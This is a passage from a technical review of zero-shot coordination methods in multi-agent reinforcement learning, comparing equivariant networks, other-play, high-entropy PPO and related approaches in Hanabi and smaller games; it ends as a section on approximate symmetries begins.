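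For example, a team could arrange the five colours in a circle and use the rule "if the hinted colour is next to the colour of the last card played, play your leftmost card; otherwise, discard it". This rule is equivariant under $D_{10}$. Suppose the last card played was red and the hint is green. The partner plays its leftmost card if the circle is red, green, blue, yellow, white, but discards it if the circle is red, blue, white, green, yellow. If two designers without shared colour names each trained such a team, their teams would have the same circle only one time in 12.

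Choosing a subgroup also means choosing an arbitrary circular order of the colours. The full group $S_5$ contains six different copies of $C_5$ and six of $D_{10}$, based on different circular orders, and the rules of Hanabi don't favour any of them. If the agents all run on the same code, they share an order without having agreed on one. Treutlein and colleagues guard against such accidental agreement by randomly relabelling each policy before pairing, but Muglich and colleagues don't report doing this.

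Muglich and colleagues attribute the better scores with $D_{10}$ partly to its size. A random colour permutation belongs to $C_5$ with probability 1/24 and to $D_{10}$ with probability 1/12. In the original version of the paper, they link this to their claim that symmetrizing merges policies that differ only by a relabelling in the group, but such merging would cover few pairs of relabelled strategies. The gains more likely come from removing a simple preference for one colour, which either group is enough to do. This may be why $C_5$ achieves most of the gain seen with $D_{10}$ for SAD and the independent Q-learners.

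Muglich and colleagues also claim that if one designer uses EQC, the other can do no better than to use it too. They add that no other pair of training methods earns more, among pairs where neither designer gains by switching alone. Their proof assumes that $G$ is the game's full symmetry group, because the training objective equals that of other-play only in that case, and Hu and colleagues had already proved the result for other-play. In Hanabi the full group contains all 120 permutations, so the proof doesn't cover the agents in either experiment.

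If some of a game's symmetries are unknown and a designer can't learn them, a subgroup may be the only option. In Hanabi all the symmetries are known, and the main reason to leave most of them out is to save compute by running the network fewer times.

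## Is it better to build the symmetry in than to train for it?

The Hanabi comparison between equivariant networks and other-play was too uneven to show which works better. A correctly symmetrized network is guaranteed to be equivariant whatever its weights, whereas other-play only gives agents an incentive to become equivariant. A third approach, strong entropy regularisation, rewards agents for keeping their choices random while they learn. It needs no list of symmetries, and in two-player Hanabi it has reached higher cross-play scores than either of the others.

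### What relabelled training data can achieve

Most research on whether to build symmetry in or train for it concerns images, molecules and moving objects. Wang (2026), in *Exact equivariance, kept through training, buys zero-shot generalisation across the symmetry group*, trained networks to predict how objects move, using only a limited range of orientations. The equivariant network's error was the same at orientations outside that range, as a short proof guarantees. An ordinary network's error grew there by a factor of about 13 in two dimensions and 17 in three. Training the ordinary network on rotated examples as well reduced the factor to between 1.06 and 1.46. The experiments were small and run on a laptop by a single author. Wang stresses that equivariance guarantees equal error across orientations but doesn't guarantee low error. In three dimensions, the equivariant network's squared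 error was 43% of what predicting no movement would give.

Learned symmetry also tends to weaken on unfamiliar inputs. *The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance* (2022) reports that image networks are less equivariant on test images than on training images, and even less on images unlike their training data. If the same holds in games, it matters for coordination, because an agent with an unfamiliar partner encounters histories it rarely saw in training. It might treat red and blue alike with its training partner but not with the new one.

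Some symmetries are also harder to learn than others. In *How Do Transformers Learn to Represent Symmetries?*, Santos-Escriche, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers to classify three-dimensional shapes, using a limited number of transformed copies of each. The networks learned to ignore shifts, rotations and changes of scale fairly easily. Combinations of these were harder, and distortions that change angles were hardest, even with many copies. It is unclear from the study where permutations of five colours would fall in this order.

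Exact equivariance doesn't always make a network more accurate. *Does equivariance matter at scale?* (Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues, 2024) compared transformers that predict collisions between rigid bodies. With enough passes through the data, training on relabelled examples made up for the ordinary network's need for more data, but the equivariant network still performed better at every compute budget tested. In predicting molecular properties, *Equivariance by Local Canonicalization* (2025) found that the equivariant model improved faster as data increased, but the model trained on rotated examples sometimes did better when data was scarce.

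### Symmetric on average

Training on relabelled data can guarantee that the average output of many networks is exactly equivariant. *Emergent Equivariance in Deep Ensembles* (Gerken and Kessel, 2024) proves this for infinitely many, infinitely wide networks that start from different random weights and train on every relabelling of every example. Their average output is equivariant throughout training, though the individual networks generally are not. *Ensembles provably learn equivariance through data augmentation* (2024) extends the proof to networks of finite width and to training on randomly chosen relabellings. The extended proof requires starting weights that favour no labelling and an architecture that isn't biased against the symmetry.

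The average policy across training runs is equivariant because each possible run has an equally likely relabelled counterpart, so their biases towards particular labels cancel. This doesn't solve zero-shot coordination. In the game with ten equal levers, each designer's player would still favour its own lever, and the average of many runs would do no better than pulling levers at random.

In *Equivariance and Augmentation for Bayesian Neural Networks*, Dong, Flinth and Gerken (2026) studied a network that learns a probability distribution over its weights. They proved that if the distribution starts out symmetric and the data contains every relabelling, gradient descent keeps it symmetric. They also proved that if training has only one best solution, that solution must be symmetric, because relabelling an asymmetric solution would give another equally good one.

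In the lever game, starting from a symmetric policy isn't enough to keep it symmetric during training. A player that pulls all ten levers equally often would continue to do so if it followed the exact gradient. In practice, chance makes one lever slightly more common in the sampled games. That lever then earns a slightly higher reward, because the partner also pulls it more often, and training amplifies the difference. The game has ten optimal solutions, and noise determines which one training reaches. A method that left only one solution would remove this problem.

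### Why high entropy leaves only one policy

Forkel and colleagues prove that enough entropy regularisation does this. The entropy of an agent's choice after history $\tau$ is

$$\text{Ent}(\pi(\cdot \mid \tau)) = -\sum_a \pi(a \mid \tau)\log \pi(a \mid \tau)$$

It is 0 when the agent is certain to take one action and highest when all actions are equally likely. Training then follows the usual gradient plus a term that pushes each choice towards randomness:

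$$\nabla J(\pi_\theta) + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t\,\nabla\,\text{Ent}(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid \tau_t))\right]$$

The entropy coefficient $\alpha$ sets the strength of that push. The theorem assumes that the policy is a table with one adjustable number $\theta(a \mid \tau)$ for each action after each history, and that action probabilities are proportional to $e^{\theta(a \mid \tau)}$. Under these assumptions, every Dec-POMDP has a finite threshold for $\alpha$ above which training that follows the gradient exactly and continuously reaches the same joint policy from any starting point. This policy is equivariant under all the game's symmetries.

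At any policy where training comes to rest, the action probabilities satisfy

$$\pi^i(a \mid \tau) \propto e^{Q^i(a \mid \tau)/\alpha}$$

where $Q^i(a \mid \tau)$ is the return agent $i$ can expect after taking action $a$ if the team otherwise keeps playing as it does now. When $\alpha$ is very large, the differences between these values hardly matter and the policy is close to uniform. The proof shows that there is exactly one resting point near the uniform policy and that training always ends up in this region. Relabelling a resting point by a game symmetry gives another resting point. Since there is only one, it must be equivariant, by the same logic as in the theorem of Dong and colleagues.

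The three-action table game from the first section shows how a convention dies out. Suppose the probability that a player picks action 1 is slightly higher than that of action 2, by $d$. Action 1 is then worth $4d$ more than action 2 to the partner, who responds with a difference of about $2pd/\alpha$, where $p$ is the total probability of actions 1 and 2. If $2p/\alpha$ is below 1, the preference shrinks with each response. Solving for $p$ at the balanced resting point gives a threshold for $\alpha$ of about 1.10. This agrees with the experiments of Forkel and colleagues, whose agents broke the symmetry at a coefficient of 1.0 but not at 1.2.

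An earlier version of the theorem also covered training with finite steps and noisy gradient estimates. In an erratum, Forkel and colleagues report a mistake in that part of the proof that they haven't been able to fix, though they still believe the result is true. For now, the theorem doesn't cover any practical training run, because they all use finite steps and sampled games, and large games also require a neural network instead of a table.

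How the algorithm uses the entropy bonus also matters. Some algorithms treat entropy as part of the reward, so an agent gains by steering the game towards situations where it can act randomly later. Forkel and colleagues add a second round to the table game, which players reach only if they get a reward of 2 in the first. There they choose among ten actions that give no reward. Because players can act randomly in the second round, raising the entropy coefficient now strengthens their incentive to agree on action 1 or action 2 in the first. In PPO, a standard policy-gradient algorithm, the entropy bonus affects only the choice at the current step, as the theorem requires.

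### Acting greedily after training

A policy trained with this much randomness may play badly. Forkel and colleagues therefore make the agents greedy after training, so that each takes its most probable action, choosing with equal probability among ties. This keeps an equivariant policy equivariant, because relabelling the history also relabels the policy's most probable actions.

At the threshold in the table game, players pick action 3 about 45% of the time and each of the others about 27% of the time, earning 0.70 on average. Once they act greedily, they always pick action 3 and earn 1. The method works here because the random policy already ranks the actions correctly. But each player learned that ranking with a partner who was also acting randomly, which causes trouble in other games.

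### Hanabi with two to five players

Forkel and colleagues trained Hanabi agents with independent PPO, in which each agent learns from its own observations. They first tried ten coefficients from 0.01 to 0.10 in the two-player game. After choosing 0.05, they trained new agents so that a lucky set of runs wouldn't inflate the result. Each cell below gives the greedy agents' self-play score, followed by their cross-play score.

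| | 2 players | 3 players | 4 players | 5 players |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **PPO, coefficient 0.01** | 24.51 / 15.45 | 24.76 / 3.57 | 24.59 / 0.31 | 24.09 / 0.32 |
| **PPO, 0.05 (0.08 for 5 players)** | 24.48 / 24.45 | 24.48 / 24.28 | 24.34 / 24.10 | 23.32 / 21.27 |
| **The same, public-private network** | 24.49 / 24.46 | 24.66 / 24.55 | 24.55 / 24.30 | 23.73 / 23.59 |
| **Off-belief learning, new implementation** | 24.35 / 24.30 | 24.48 / 24.47 | not run | not run |

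The public-private network keeps only public information in its memory and processes the partners' hands separately. It helped most with five players, where it raised the cross-play score by more than two points.

With two players, high-entropy PPO beat off-belief learning by 0.15 points. A variant of off-belief learning had held the previous record of 24.30. With three players, PPO was ahead only when it used the public-private network, by 0.08 points. Each method was run four times, and the standard errors of about 0.02 don't account for pairings that share agents, so the ranking at the top is less certain than these errors suggest. By contrast, raising the entropy coefficient from 0.01 to 0.05 gained nine points with two players and more than twenty with three or four.

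The low-entropy score of 15.45 is unstable. In another set of four runs with the same stated settings, Forkel and colleagues measured 22.78. The high-entropy score hardly changed, from 24.45 to 24.48. One would expect this pattern if low-entropy runs sometimes arrive at the same conventions by chance and high-entropy runs differ little in their conventions.

A high coefficient wasn't enough on its own. The results also depended on $\lambda$, a PPO setting that controls how much training relies on a second network's estimates of future reward rather than the rewards the agents actually received. At a coefficient of 0.05, cross-play was 24.48 with $\lambda = 0.9$ but 16.18 with $\lambda = 0.8$, even though self-play was slightly higher at 0.8. Forkel and colleagues suggest that errors in the estimates can favour one colour and so lead the agents to break the symmetry. With $\lambda = 1$, which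 removes the reliance on estimates, cross-play and self-play both fell to 14.96.

As in the lever game, agreement between runs in the same simulator doesn't rule out a shared preference for one label, here a colour.

### Where high entropy fails

In Overcooked, a game about preparing meals together, cross-play scores sometimes kept improving up to a coefficient of 0.50, at least five times what earlier studies had used. In Yokai, by contrast, self-play and cross-play scores matched only when the coefficient was too high for the agents to learn to play, and making them greedy didn't help. Forkel and colleagues conclude that coordination is probably impossible above Yokai's threshold, though they say other settings might do better.

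A small signalling game from the work on off-belief learning shows how this can happen. Alice sees a pet, which is equally likely to be a cat or a dog. She can send Bob the signal "on" or "off" without losing points, give up points to reveal the pet to him, or bail out for 1 point. Unless she bails out, Bob then either guesses the pet, scoring 10 if he is right and −10 if he is wrong, or bails out for 1 point.

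In self-play, the best teams earn 10 by letting "on" mean one pet and "off" the other. If two teams use opposite codes, pairing Alice from one team with Bob from the other earns −10. Swapping cats and dogs leaves the game unchanged, so an equivariant Alice must send "on" equally often for both pets, and Bob learns nothing from the signal. The best equivariant strategy is to reveal the pet and let Bob guess it, which earns 10 minus the penalty for revealing.

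When the penalty for revealing the pet is 3, agents trained with entropy coefficients from 8.1 to 8.5 find this strategy and earn 7. When the penalty is 8, the strategy would still earn 2, but above the entropy threshold Alice bails out and earns 1, because Bob acts so randomly in training that she can't rely on him to name the pet she reveals.

### A hard constraint in the cat/dog game

Forkel and colleagues didn't try an equivariant network in this game, but the formula for resting points lets us calculate what it would do.

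If the policies are equivariant, Bob's choices after seeing the pet depend only on the coefficient $\alpha$. He guesses right, guesses wrong or bails out in the proportions $e^{10/\alpha}$, $e^{-10/\alpha}$ and $e^{1/\alpha}$. At $\alpha = 8.1$, he is right 71% of the time, and his choice earns 6.71 on average. Alice's expected returns are then as follows.

| Coefficient | Reveal, cost 3 | Reveal, cost 8 | Signal | Bail out |
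|---|---|---|---|---|
| **2** | 6.90 | 1.90 | 0.45 | 1 |
| **4** | 6.03 | 1.03 | 0.39 | 1 |
| **6** | 4.84 | −0.16 | 0.37 | 1 |
| **8.1** | 3.71 | −1.29 | 0.36 | 1 |

At a cost of 8, Alice prefers revealing only if the coefficient is below about 4.0. But an unconstrained team needs a much higher one to avoid a private code. If Alice's signals lean slightly towards a code, by an amount $\varepsilon$, Bob's best response leads her to lean by about

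$$\frac{200}{\alpha^2\,(2 + e^{1/\alpha})}\,\varepsilon$$

The lean disappears only if the fraction is below 1, which requires an entropy coefficient above about 8.0. This matches the experiments with a revealing cost of 3, where the agents' policies still broke the symmetry at 7.9 but not at 8.1. When revealing costs 8, the best equivariant strategy also requires a coefficient below 4.0, so entropy alone can't produce it.

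A hard constraint rules out the code at any coefficient, so the coefficient no longer has to be above 8.0. A designer could then train with a coefficient of 2. Alice would reveal the pet about 38% of the time in training, more often than she would take any other action, and the greedy team would earn 2.

Some entropy would still be useful. At the start of training Bob chooses at random, so revealing with a penalty of 8 earns Alice −7.67 on average. Without an entropy bonus, she might nearly stop revealing before Bob learned to use what he sees.

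The constraint doesn't help in every game where high entropy fails. Forkel and colleagues describe another game in which two players earn 3 if both pick action 1 or both pick action 2, 2 if both pick action 3, and nothing otherwise. The best equivariant policy is to pick action 3. With high entropy, the greedy players instead choose randomly between actions 1 and 2 and earn 1.5. An equivariant network that starts from the uniform policy and follows the gradient also ends up choosing randomly between actions 1 and 2, for the same reason as in the lever game. It reaches action 3 only if it starts by giving actions 1 and 2 a total probability below $4/7$. Trying several starting points can therefore help an equivariant network, but not a team trained above the entropy threshold, because every start then leads to the same policy.

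That uniqueness is also an advantage, because in the theorem's setting high entropy rules out disagreements that equivariance allows, such as whether to use the stack-order code forwards or backwards.

### Prior knowledge and compute

| | What the designer must supply | What is guaranteed | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Equivariant network** | The symmetries | Equivariance at any weights | One network run per relabelling, if it averages |
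| **Other-play** | The symmetries | Nothing exact after real training | Learning every relabelling from examples |
| **High entropy** | A suitable coefficient | One equivariant policy, in the tabular theorem | Many training runs to find the coefficient |
| **Off-belief learning** | A starting policy and access to the simulator | One result per starting policy, in theory | Training several levels in turn |

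On one L40S graphics processor, a PPO run by Forkel and colleagues took more than 40 hours for two players and more than 100 for five. Off-belief learning up to level 6 took more than 240 hours for two players. It also needs a separate network to estimate the hidden cards, and Muglich and colleagues consider its need for simulator access a drawback.

A single high-entropy run therefore takes much less time, but finding the right entropy coefficient takes many runs. The two-player search used four runs at each of ten coefficients, or more than 1,600 hours for one type of network. The designer also has to measure cross-play, because low coefficients score better in self-play.

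If the symmetries are known, an equivariant network makes it unnecessary to search for a coefficient that removes colour preferences. Other-play keeps the ordinary network and its compute requirements, but agents trained this way improve when they are symmetrized, which suggests that other-play may leave some of the symmetry unlearned.

### The missing comparison

The Hanabi studies don't show whether building the symmetry in still helps once the entropy coefficient is well chosen. The best agents that Muglich and colleagues trained for equivariance scored 16.08 in cross-play, about eight points less than high-entropy PPO. But those equivariant agents used a different algorithm, which learns the values of moves and has no entropy coefficient. Forkel and colleagues varied the coefficient but used only ordinary networks.

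A fair test would train an equivariant network and an unconstrained one with the same algorithm over the full range of coefficients and choose $\lambda$ separately for each. Adding other-play would show whether relabelled data gives the same benefit as the constraint. Each run should appear in only one pair so that the standard errors are correct.

In two-player Hanabi, equivariance has little room to make a difference at the best entropy coefficient, where cross-play is already within 0.03 points of self-play. Testing it at low coefficients would be more informative, because if equivariant agents still had a large gap between self-play and cross-play at 0.01, the cause would have to be conventions that respect the colour symmetry. Yokai would be a better test of whether equivariance can improve on the best result from entropy alone, because an equivariant network might learn at a coefficient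 low enough for skilled play.

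## When do equivariant agents still fail to coordinate?

An equivariant agent scores the same with its training partner as with any relabelled copy of that partner. Coordination can still fail when a new partner follows a different equivariant policy, or one that isn't equivariant. It can also fail in games where the options stay interchangeable until a player does something to distinguish them.

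### Repeat or switch

The two-lever, two-round game from the comparison of symmetrizers shows how two equivariant policies can fail to coordinate. The players score 1 for a match and −1 for a mismatch, and they see each other's first choice before the second round.

An equivariant player has to pick its first lever at random. If the players match, they can both pull the same lever again or both switch to the other one. Equivariance permits both rules because neither favours a lever. After a mismatch, two players with the same rule can do no better than choose at random again, each with equal odds.

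| First round | Both repeat | Both switch | One repeats, one switches |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Match** | 1 + 1 = 2 | 1 + 1 = 2 | 1 − 1 = 0 |
| **Mismatch** | −1 + 0 = −1 | −1 + 0 = −1 | −1 + 0 = −1 |
| **Average** | 1/2 | 1/2 | −1/2 |

Treutlein and colleagues prove that "repeat" and "switch" both achieve the best possible other-play return, 1/2. It follows from the rules of the game that an agent that repeats and an agent that switches earn −1/2 together. If half of all training runs produce "repeat" and half produce "switch", a random pairing earns 0 on average, no better than pulling levers at random.

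The experiments came very close to this even split. Of 320 teams trained with other-play, 51% learned to repeat and 49% learned to switch. Ten of these teams averaged −0.03 in cross-play, which is what six teams of one kind and four of the other would score.

Treutlein and colleagues suggest that such clashes may explain why plain other-play agents score about eight points less in cross-play than in self-play in Hanabi. Symmetrizing recovered about one point of this gap, which may have been due to incomplete training. Much of the rest could come from conventions that respect the colour symmetry.

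A game symmetry must use the same relabelling throughout the game, so none can turn "repeat" into "switch". Harsanyi and Selten's looser notion of symmetry, which allows a separate relabelling in each round, removes the clash but forces the players to choose at random in the second round, so they earn 0. Treutlein and colleagues ask whether an intermediate notion of symmetry could prevent such ties and still let players use what happened in the first round.

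Strong entropy regularisation doesn't solve the problem either. Suppose both players repeat after a match with probability $1/2 + \varepsilon$. Repeating is worth $4\varepsilon$ more than switching, so with an entropy coefficient of $\alpha$, each player responds by repeating with probability about $1/2 + \varepsilon/\alpha$. If $\alpha$ is above 1, the preference shrinks to zero and the players choose at random in the second round. If $\alpha$ is below 1, the preference grows, and the players learn one of the rules at random. Treutlein and colleagues tried coefficients of 1, 0.5, 0.1 and 0.05, and used 0.5 because it was the highest at which training converged quickly to a nearly optimal policy.

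### Ranking the tied policies

Treutlein and colleagues propose other-play with tie-breaking. Each designer trains several teams with other-play, scores them with a function all the designers agreed on, and keeps the highest-scoring team. The function must not depend on the names of the levers, since the designers may have named them differently.

To score a team, a program records 2,048 of its games, giving each player a random relabelling. It then numbers the levers in the order they appear, so "both pull A, then both pull B" and "both pull B, then both pull A" become the same record, "0, 0, then 1, 1". A neural network with fixed random weights turns each record into a number, and the team's score is the average of these numbers. The program also averages over the order of the players.

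If a designer trains $K$ teams and each is equally likely to learn either rule, all of them miss the higher-ranked rule with probability $2^{-K}$. The expected cross-play score is then

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(1 - 2^{1-K}\right)^2$$

which gives 0, 0.13, 0.38 and 0.49 for 1, 2, 4 and 8 teams. Treutlein and colleagues measured −0.03, 0.14, 0.48 and 0.50. They also prove that an exact version of the method is optimal when designers share an algorithm but no labels.

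Treutlein and colleagues still don't consider this a satisfactory solution, because the designers have to use the same random weights, which are as arbitrary as an agreement to pull lever A. Only four of the 20 sets of weights they tried ranked "repeat" above "switch", although they consider repeating the more reasonable choice. A preference for simple rules, or for policies whose actions are more strongly correlated, would select "repeat" for a reason that other designers might also think of. They therefore suggest that designers should share only high-level ideas, and not seeds, parameters or code, but admit that the boundary is vague.

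Their second game shows that ranking can't help if training never produces the sensible policy. This game has a third lever, and pulling it in either of the first two rounds always loses a point. In a third round, the team earns 1 if player 1 pulls this lever, whatever player 2 does. This gives the players different roles, so a team can adopt the rule that player 2 always moves to player 1's lever after a mismatch, or that player 1 always moves to player 2's. Along with "repeat" and "switch", that makes four rules, each earning 2.

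Training produced all four rules, in 44%, 21%, 19% and 16% of runs. The average cross-play score was 0.90 without tie-breaking and 1.97 when each designer ranked 32 teams. Treutlein and colleagues note that designers could also choose the rule that training finds most often. This works in this game but not in the two-lever game, where training finds the rules equally often.

They still regard the choice of who moves as arbitrary and would prefer both players to toss coins after a mismatch. That policy's return is only 1.5, so other-play excludes it before tie-breaking is applied. Training an equivariant network to maximise its return would exclude the policy for the same reason.

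### Why a third lever helps

The tie disappears when all three levers are interchangeable, a version Muglich and colleagues describe in *Expected Return Symmetries*. After a match, the players can coordinate reliably only by repeating their choice, because nothing distinguishes the other two levers. After a mismatch, both can move to the one lever that neither has pulled.

They match in the first round with probability 1/3 and always match in the second. If a match pays 1 and a mismatch pays 0, the expected return is

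$$\tfrac{1}{3}(1 + 1) + \tfrac{2}{3}(0 + 1) = \tfrac{4}{3}$$

Muglich and colleagues report this figure. They write that a mismatch loses a point, which would make the return 2/3, but their reward formula gives 0 for a mismatch.

Other-play handles this game well, and an equivariant network could represent the same policy. Off-belief learning fails, according to Muglich and colleagues, because agents that assume random play end up playing at random. Entropy regularisation above its threshold should have the same effect. Renaming the levers only in the second round changes the names of the choices but not their values, so a training method that can produce only one result must treat all three levers alike in that round. The players would then earn 2/3 instead of 4/3.

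### Cards that stay interchangeable

The three-lever players can coordinate because their first choices give them a way to tell the levers apart. In *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Benintendi, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2026) study a game in which ordinary agents never get such a signal. In their Card Alignment Game, two agents see five cards of different colours. Each agent points at cards for seven steps, then privately selects one. They earn 1 if they select the same card and 0 otherwise.

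In other-play training, each agent sees the colours and positions of the cards under its own random relabelling. It also sees whether it is at the final step, but not where its partner is pointing. All five cards therefore remain interchangeable, and an equivariant pair can match only one time in five.

People in this position might follow each other's gaze. Benintendi and colleagues' method, Mutual Attention for zero-shot TEaming (MATE), gives agents a similar ability. Each agent's network computes an attention map, a set of weights that determines how much it draws on each part of the image. At every step, the agent also receives its partner's map from the previous step, translated into its own labels.

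An extra term in the training objective ties the attention maps to objects. It sums an agent's attention on each card and pushes the totals towards the cards its partner attends to now and in later steps, with less weight on later steps. The agents otherwise learn by independent PPO with other-play.

MATE agents scored 0.872 in self-play and 0.823 in cross-play. Ordinary PPO agents solved the game with their training partners but scored at chance with others. Plain other-play stayed at chance in both settings. High-entropy PPO also stayed at chance in cross-play, even with entropy coefficients up to 100,000.

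This comparison is uneven, because only MATE agents can see any of what their partner is doing. But removing parts of MATE shows that access to the partner's attention isn't enough. Without other-play, the agents formed private conventions again, scoring perfectly in self-play but at chance level in cross-play. Without the extra training term, they still saw each other's attention but coordinated no better than chance.

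A simple equivariant strategy would do even better if each agent could show its partner one card per step. Each agent starts with a random card. Whenever their cards differ, each agent keeps its own or switches to its partner's with equal probability, so they match half the time and then keep the matching cards. They have seven chances to correct a first mismatch, including the final selection, so they fail with probability $\tfrac{4}{5} \times (\tfrac{1}{2})^7$, or less than 1%. MATE agents from different runs failed in about 18% of games.

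The random first choice matters if the network is exactly equivariant. Such a network treats all five cards the same at the start, so without randomness it would spread its attention evenly over them. Its partner would do the same, and neither would ever single out a card for the other to follow. MATE uses ordinary networks, which may keep small biases toward particular cards and so give the partner one to follow.

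### Foraging and cooking

Benintendi and colleagues also tested MATE in two larger games. In Level-Based Foraging, two agents have 50 steps to collect eight apples on a 12 × 12 grid, and they must load each apple together. Other-play flips each agent's view of the grid horizontally or vertically at random.

The apples lie in different places, so equivariance under these flips doesn't force the agents to treat the apples alike. As with "repeat" and "switch", the agents can follow many sensible rules for choosing the next apple, and agents from different runs may use different rules. The agents also see the whole grid, so even without MATE they can watch each other move. The attention maps let an agent find out sooner where its partner is heading.

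OvercookedV2 is a cooking game in which agents see only part of the kitchen. In the layout used here, one agent sees the recipe and the other has to infer it from what its partner carries and puts in the pot. Other-play swaps the two ingredients at random. An agent receives only the part of its partner's attention map that covers the agent's own view, so the map doesn't reveal the recipe directly.

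| | PPO, self-play | PPO, cross-play | MATE, self-play | MATE, cross-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Card Alignment Game** | about 1 | about 0.2 | 0.872 | 0.823 |
| **Level-Based Foraging** | 0.356 | 0.229 | 0.460 | 0.446 |
| **OvercookedV2** | 167.6 | 104.2 | 143.3 | 132.2 |

In foraging, MATE had the highest self-play and cross-play scores of any method. Other-play narrowed the gap between the two scores but lowered the self-play score. High-entropy PPO improved both scores without closing the gap.

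The evidence from OvercookedV2 is weaker. MATE scored 132.2 ± 3.0 in cross-play, compared with 125.3 ± 14.4 for high-entropy PPO and 116.8 ± 10.9 for other-play. Each average comes from six separate pairs of runs, and the standard errors are too large to establish that MATE is better than either method. The agents' views overlapped for only about 262 of the 400 time steps, which limited how much the attention signal could help.

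Changing the input image seems to have mattered more than attention. An earlier study measured 47 ± 15.2 for other-play in this game. Benintendi and colleagues centred each agent's view on the agent itself, and they attribute the rise to 116.8 to this change. With the old images, the agents had also formed conventions about fixed positions in the kitchen, which swapping the ingredients did not prevent.

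MATE needs a program that detects the relevant objects during training. It also needs a partner that shares its attention map, so an agent trained by another method would have to compute a compatible map.

### Partners trained by other methods

The best equivariant choice can be a bad one if the partner isn't equivariant. In the one-shot game with nine levers worth 1 and a tenth worth 0.9, an equivariant pair does best by pulling the tenth. A self-play partner always pulls one of the other nine, so an agent that pulls the tenth earns nothing when paired with it. As Treutlein and colleagues note, an agent trained to work with a population of self-play agents would pick one of the nine at random, which earns 1/9 on average.

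An agent that is equivariant under all 120 colour permutations of Hanabi is guaranteed to score the same with every relabelled version of its partner's convention, but that score may be low.

Cross-play tests usually miss this problem because they pair agents trained by the same method. In *Any-Play*, Lucas and Allen (2022) took 128 two-player Hanabi agents from nine training methods and had each pair play 2,500 games, almost 41 million in total. The table shows average scores with partners from the same method, from the other eight methods, and from three methods that weren't designed for unfamiliar partners. "Card prediction" means that the agents also learned to predict information about their own hidden cards.

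| | Same method | Other methods | Methods not designed for unfamiliar partners |
|---|---|---|---|
| **SAD** | 4.5 | 7.3 | not measured |
| **SAD, card prediction** | 17.7 | 13.1 | 5.9 |
| **Other-play** | 15.3 | 12.2 | 5.8 |
| **Other-play, card prediction** | 22.1 | 13.1 | 5.6 |
| **Off-belief learning** | 24.2 | 5.2 | 1.0 |
| **Any-Play, card prediction** | 20.4 | 14.2 | 7.4 |

Off-belief agents were the best partners for each other but the worst for agents trained by other methods. Lucas and Allen attribute this to all off-belief runs approaching a single policy. Agents trained by other methods are unlikely to have learned that policy, and off-belief training does nothing to make it robust to partners with different policies.

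Other-play raised the SAD agents' score with partners trained by other methods from 7.3 to 12.2. For agents that already learned to predict cards, other-play's relabelling raised the score with partners trained by the same method by more than four points, but left the score with partners trained by other methods at 13.1.

Any-Play, Lucas and Allen's method, trains an agent to adapt. At the start of each training game, the first player receives a random number, and both players earn an extra reward if the second can work out the number from how the first plays. The first player therefore learns many recognisably different styles, and the second learns to respond to each. Only the second player takes part in the tests.

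This gave the highest scores with other methods but lowered the self-play score to 22.5, from 24.1 for the same agents without Any-Play. The method also has a setting that designers must choose well. In a small signalling game like the one with the cat and the dog, ten separately trained agents all coordinated perfectly when there were four possible numbers, but not with two, three, five or six.

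The averages depend on which agents are in the pool. Of the 104 existing agents, 74 were built on SAD and only five used off-belief learning. A pool with more off-belief agents would have improved off-belief learning's average. The pool had no equivariant networks, so their score with unfamiliar methods is unknown. The other-play results suggest that removing colour preferences helps most when an agent has little else making it compatible with others.

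Across the nine methods, the correlation between agents' scores with partners from the same method and their scores with partners from other methods was only 0.24. A high score in the usual cross-play test is therefore poor evidence that an agent will work well with a different kind of partner.

### Human partners

When Hu and colleagues introduced other-play, they tested it with people and found that people did better at Hanabi with an other-play agent than with a self-play agent. Treutlein and colleagues cite this result as evidence that zero-shot coordination can help people work with AI.

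Lucas and Allen report a less encouraging later experiment, in which Siu and colleagues had people play Hanabi with an agent that had one of the best cross-play scores of the time. The players reacted strongly against it and much preferred an agent that its designers hadn't optimised for cross-play. This result concerns what people liked, so it doesn't contradict the scores in the first experiment. But people may give up on a partner they find frustrating, even if the team scores well.

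Human partners bring associations that aren't in the rules of a game. Many people associate red with "stop" and green with "go", so a Hanabi player might hesitate to play a card after a red hint, even though the game treats red like any other colour. Such shared associations are focal points, like the meeting places in Schelling's puzzle.

An agent that is equivariant to all 120 colour permutations has to ignore these associations. If its partner hints red as a warning and uses other colours to ask for a card to be played, the agent can't know from the start that red is the exception. It can still learn this during the game, for example from the rule "if a card failed after a hint of some colour, don't play on that colour again", but it has to lose a fuse token first.

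A designer could keep only the 24 permutations that leave red in place. The agent could then treat red differently from the other colours, but self-play might produce "red means play" as easily as the meaning people give red. The agent would have to learn the human meaning from records of human play or from a model of human players. The remaining symmetry would still stop it from inventing meanings for the other four colours.

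The *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues, 2025) tests Hanabi agents by pairing them with models trained on records of human games. These models are cheaper than human testers and give more repeatable results. An equivariant agent's score with them would show how much it loses by ignoring the human conventions that the models have learned.

The Hanabi experiments with equivariant networks used only other trained agents as partners. Benintendi and colleagues also used only AI partners, and they leave open whether people could interpret or use MATE's attention signal. Other-play has been tested with people, but it only approximates equivariance, so those results don't show whether equivariant networks coordinate well with people.

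## What happens when a symmetry is only approximate?

Swapping two colours in Hanabi leaves the game unchanged, but few real tasks have such exact symmetries. Suppose several robots have to reach a target on open ground. Without wind, rotating the scene also rotates their best moves. A steady wind breaks this symmetry, because rotating the robots and the target doesn't rotate the wind.

Yu, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Leveraging Partial Symmetry for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, define such cases by how much a relabelling $g$ can change the rewards and the dynamics. For every state $s$ and joint action $a$, they require

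$$|R(s,a) - R(g \cdot s, g \cdot a)| \le \epsilon, \qquad \text{MMD}\left(T(\cdot \mid s,a),\, T_g(\cdot \mid s,a)\right) \le \delta$$

Here $T_g$ gives the distribution of next states after the relabelled move, translated back into the old names. The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) is the largest difference between a function's averages under the two distributions, taken over all functions in a chosen class. If $\epsilon$ and $\delta$ are both 0, the symmetry is exact.

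### Two levers that pay almost the same

Two players each pull lever A or lever B. They earn 1 if both pull A, 1.01 if both pull B, and nothing if they differ. Swapping the levers is an approximate symmetry with $\epsilon = 0.01$.

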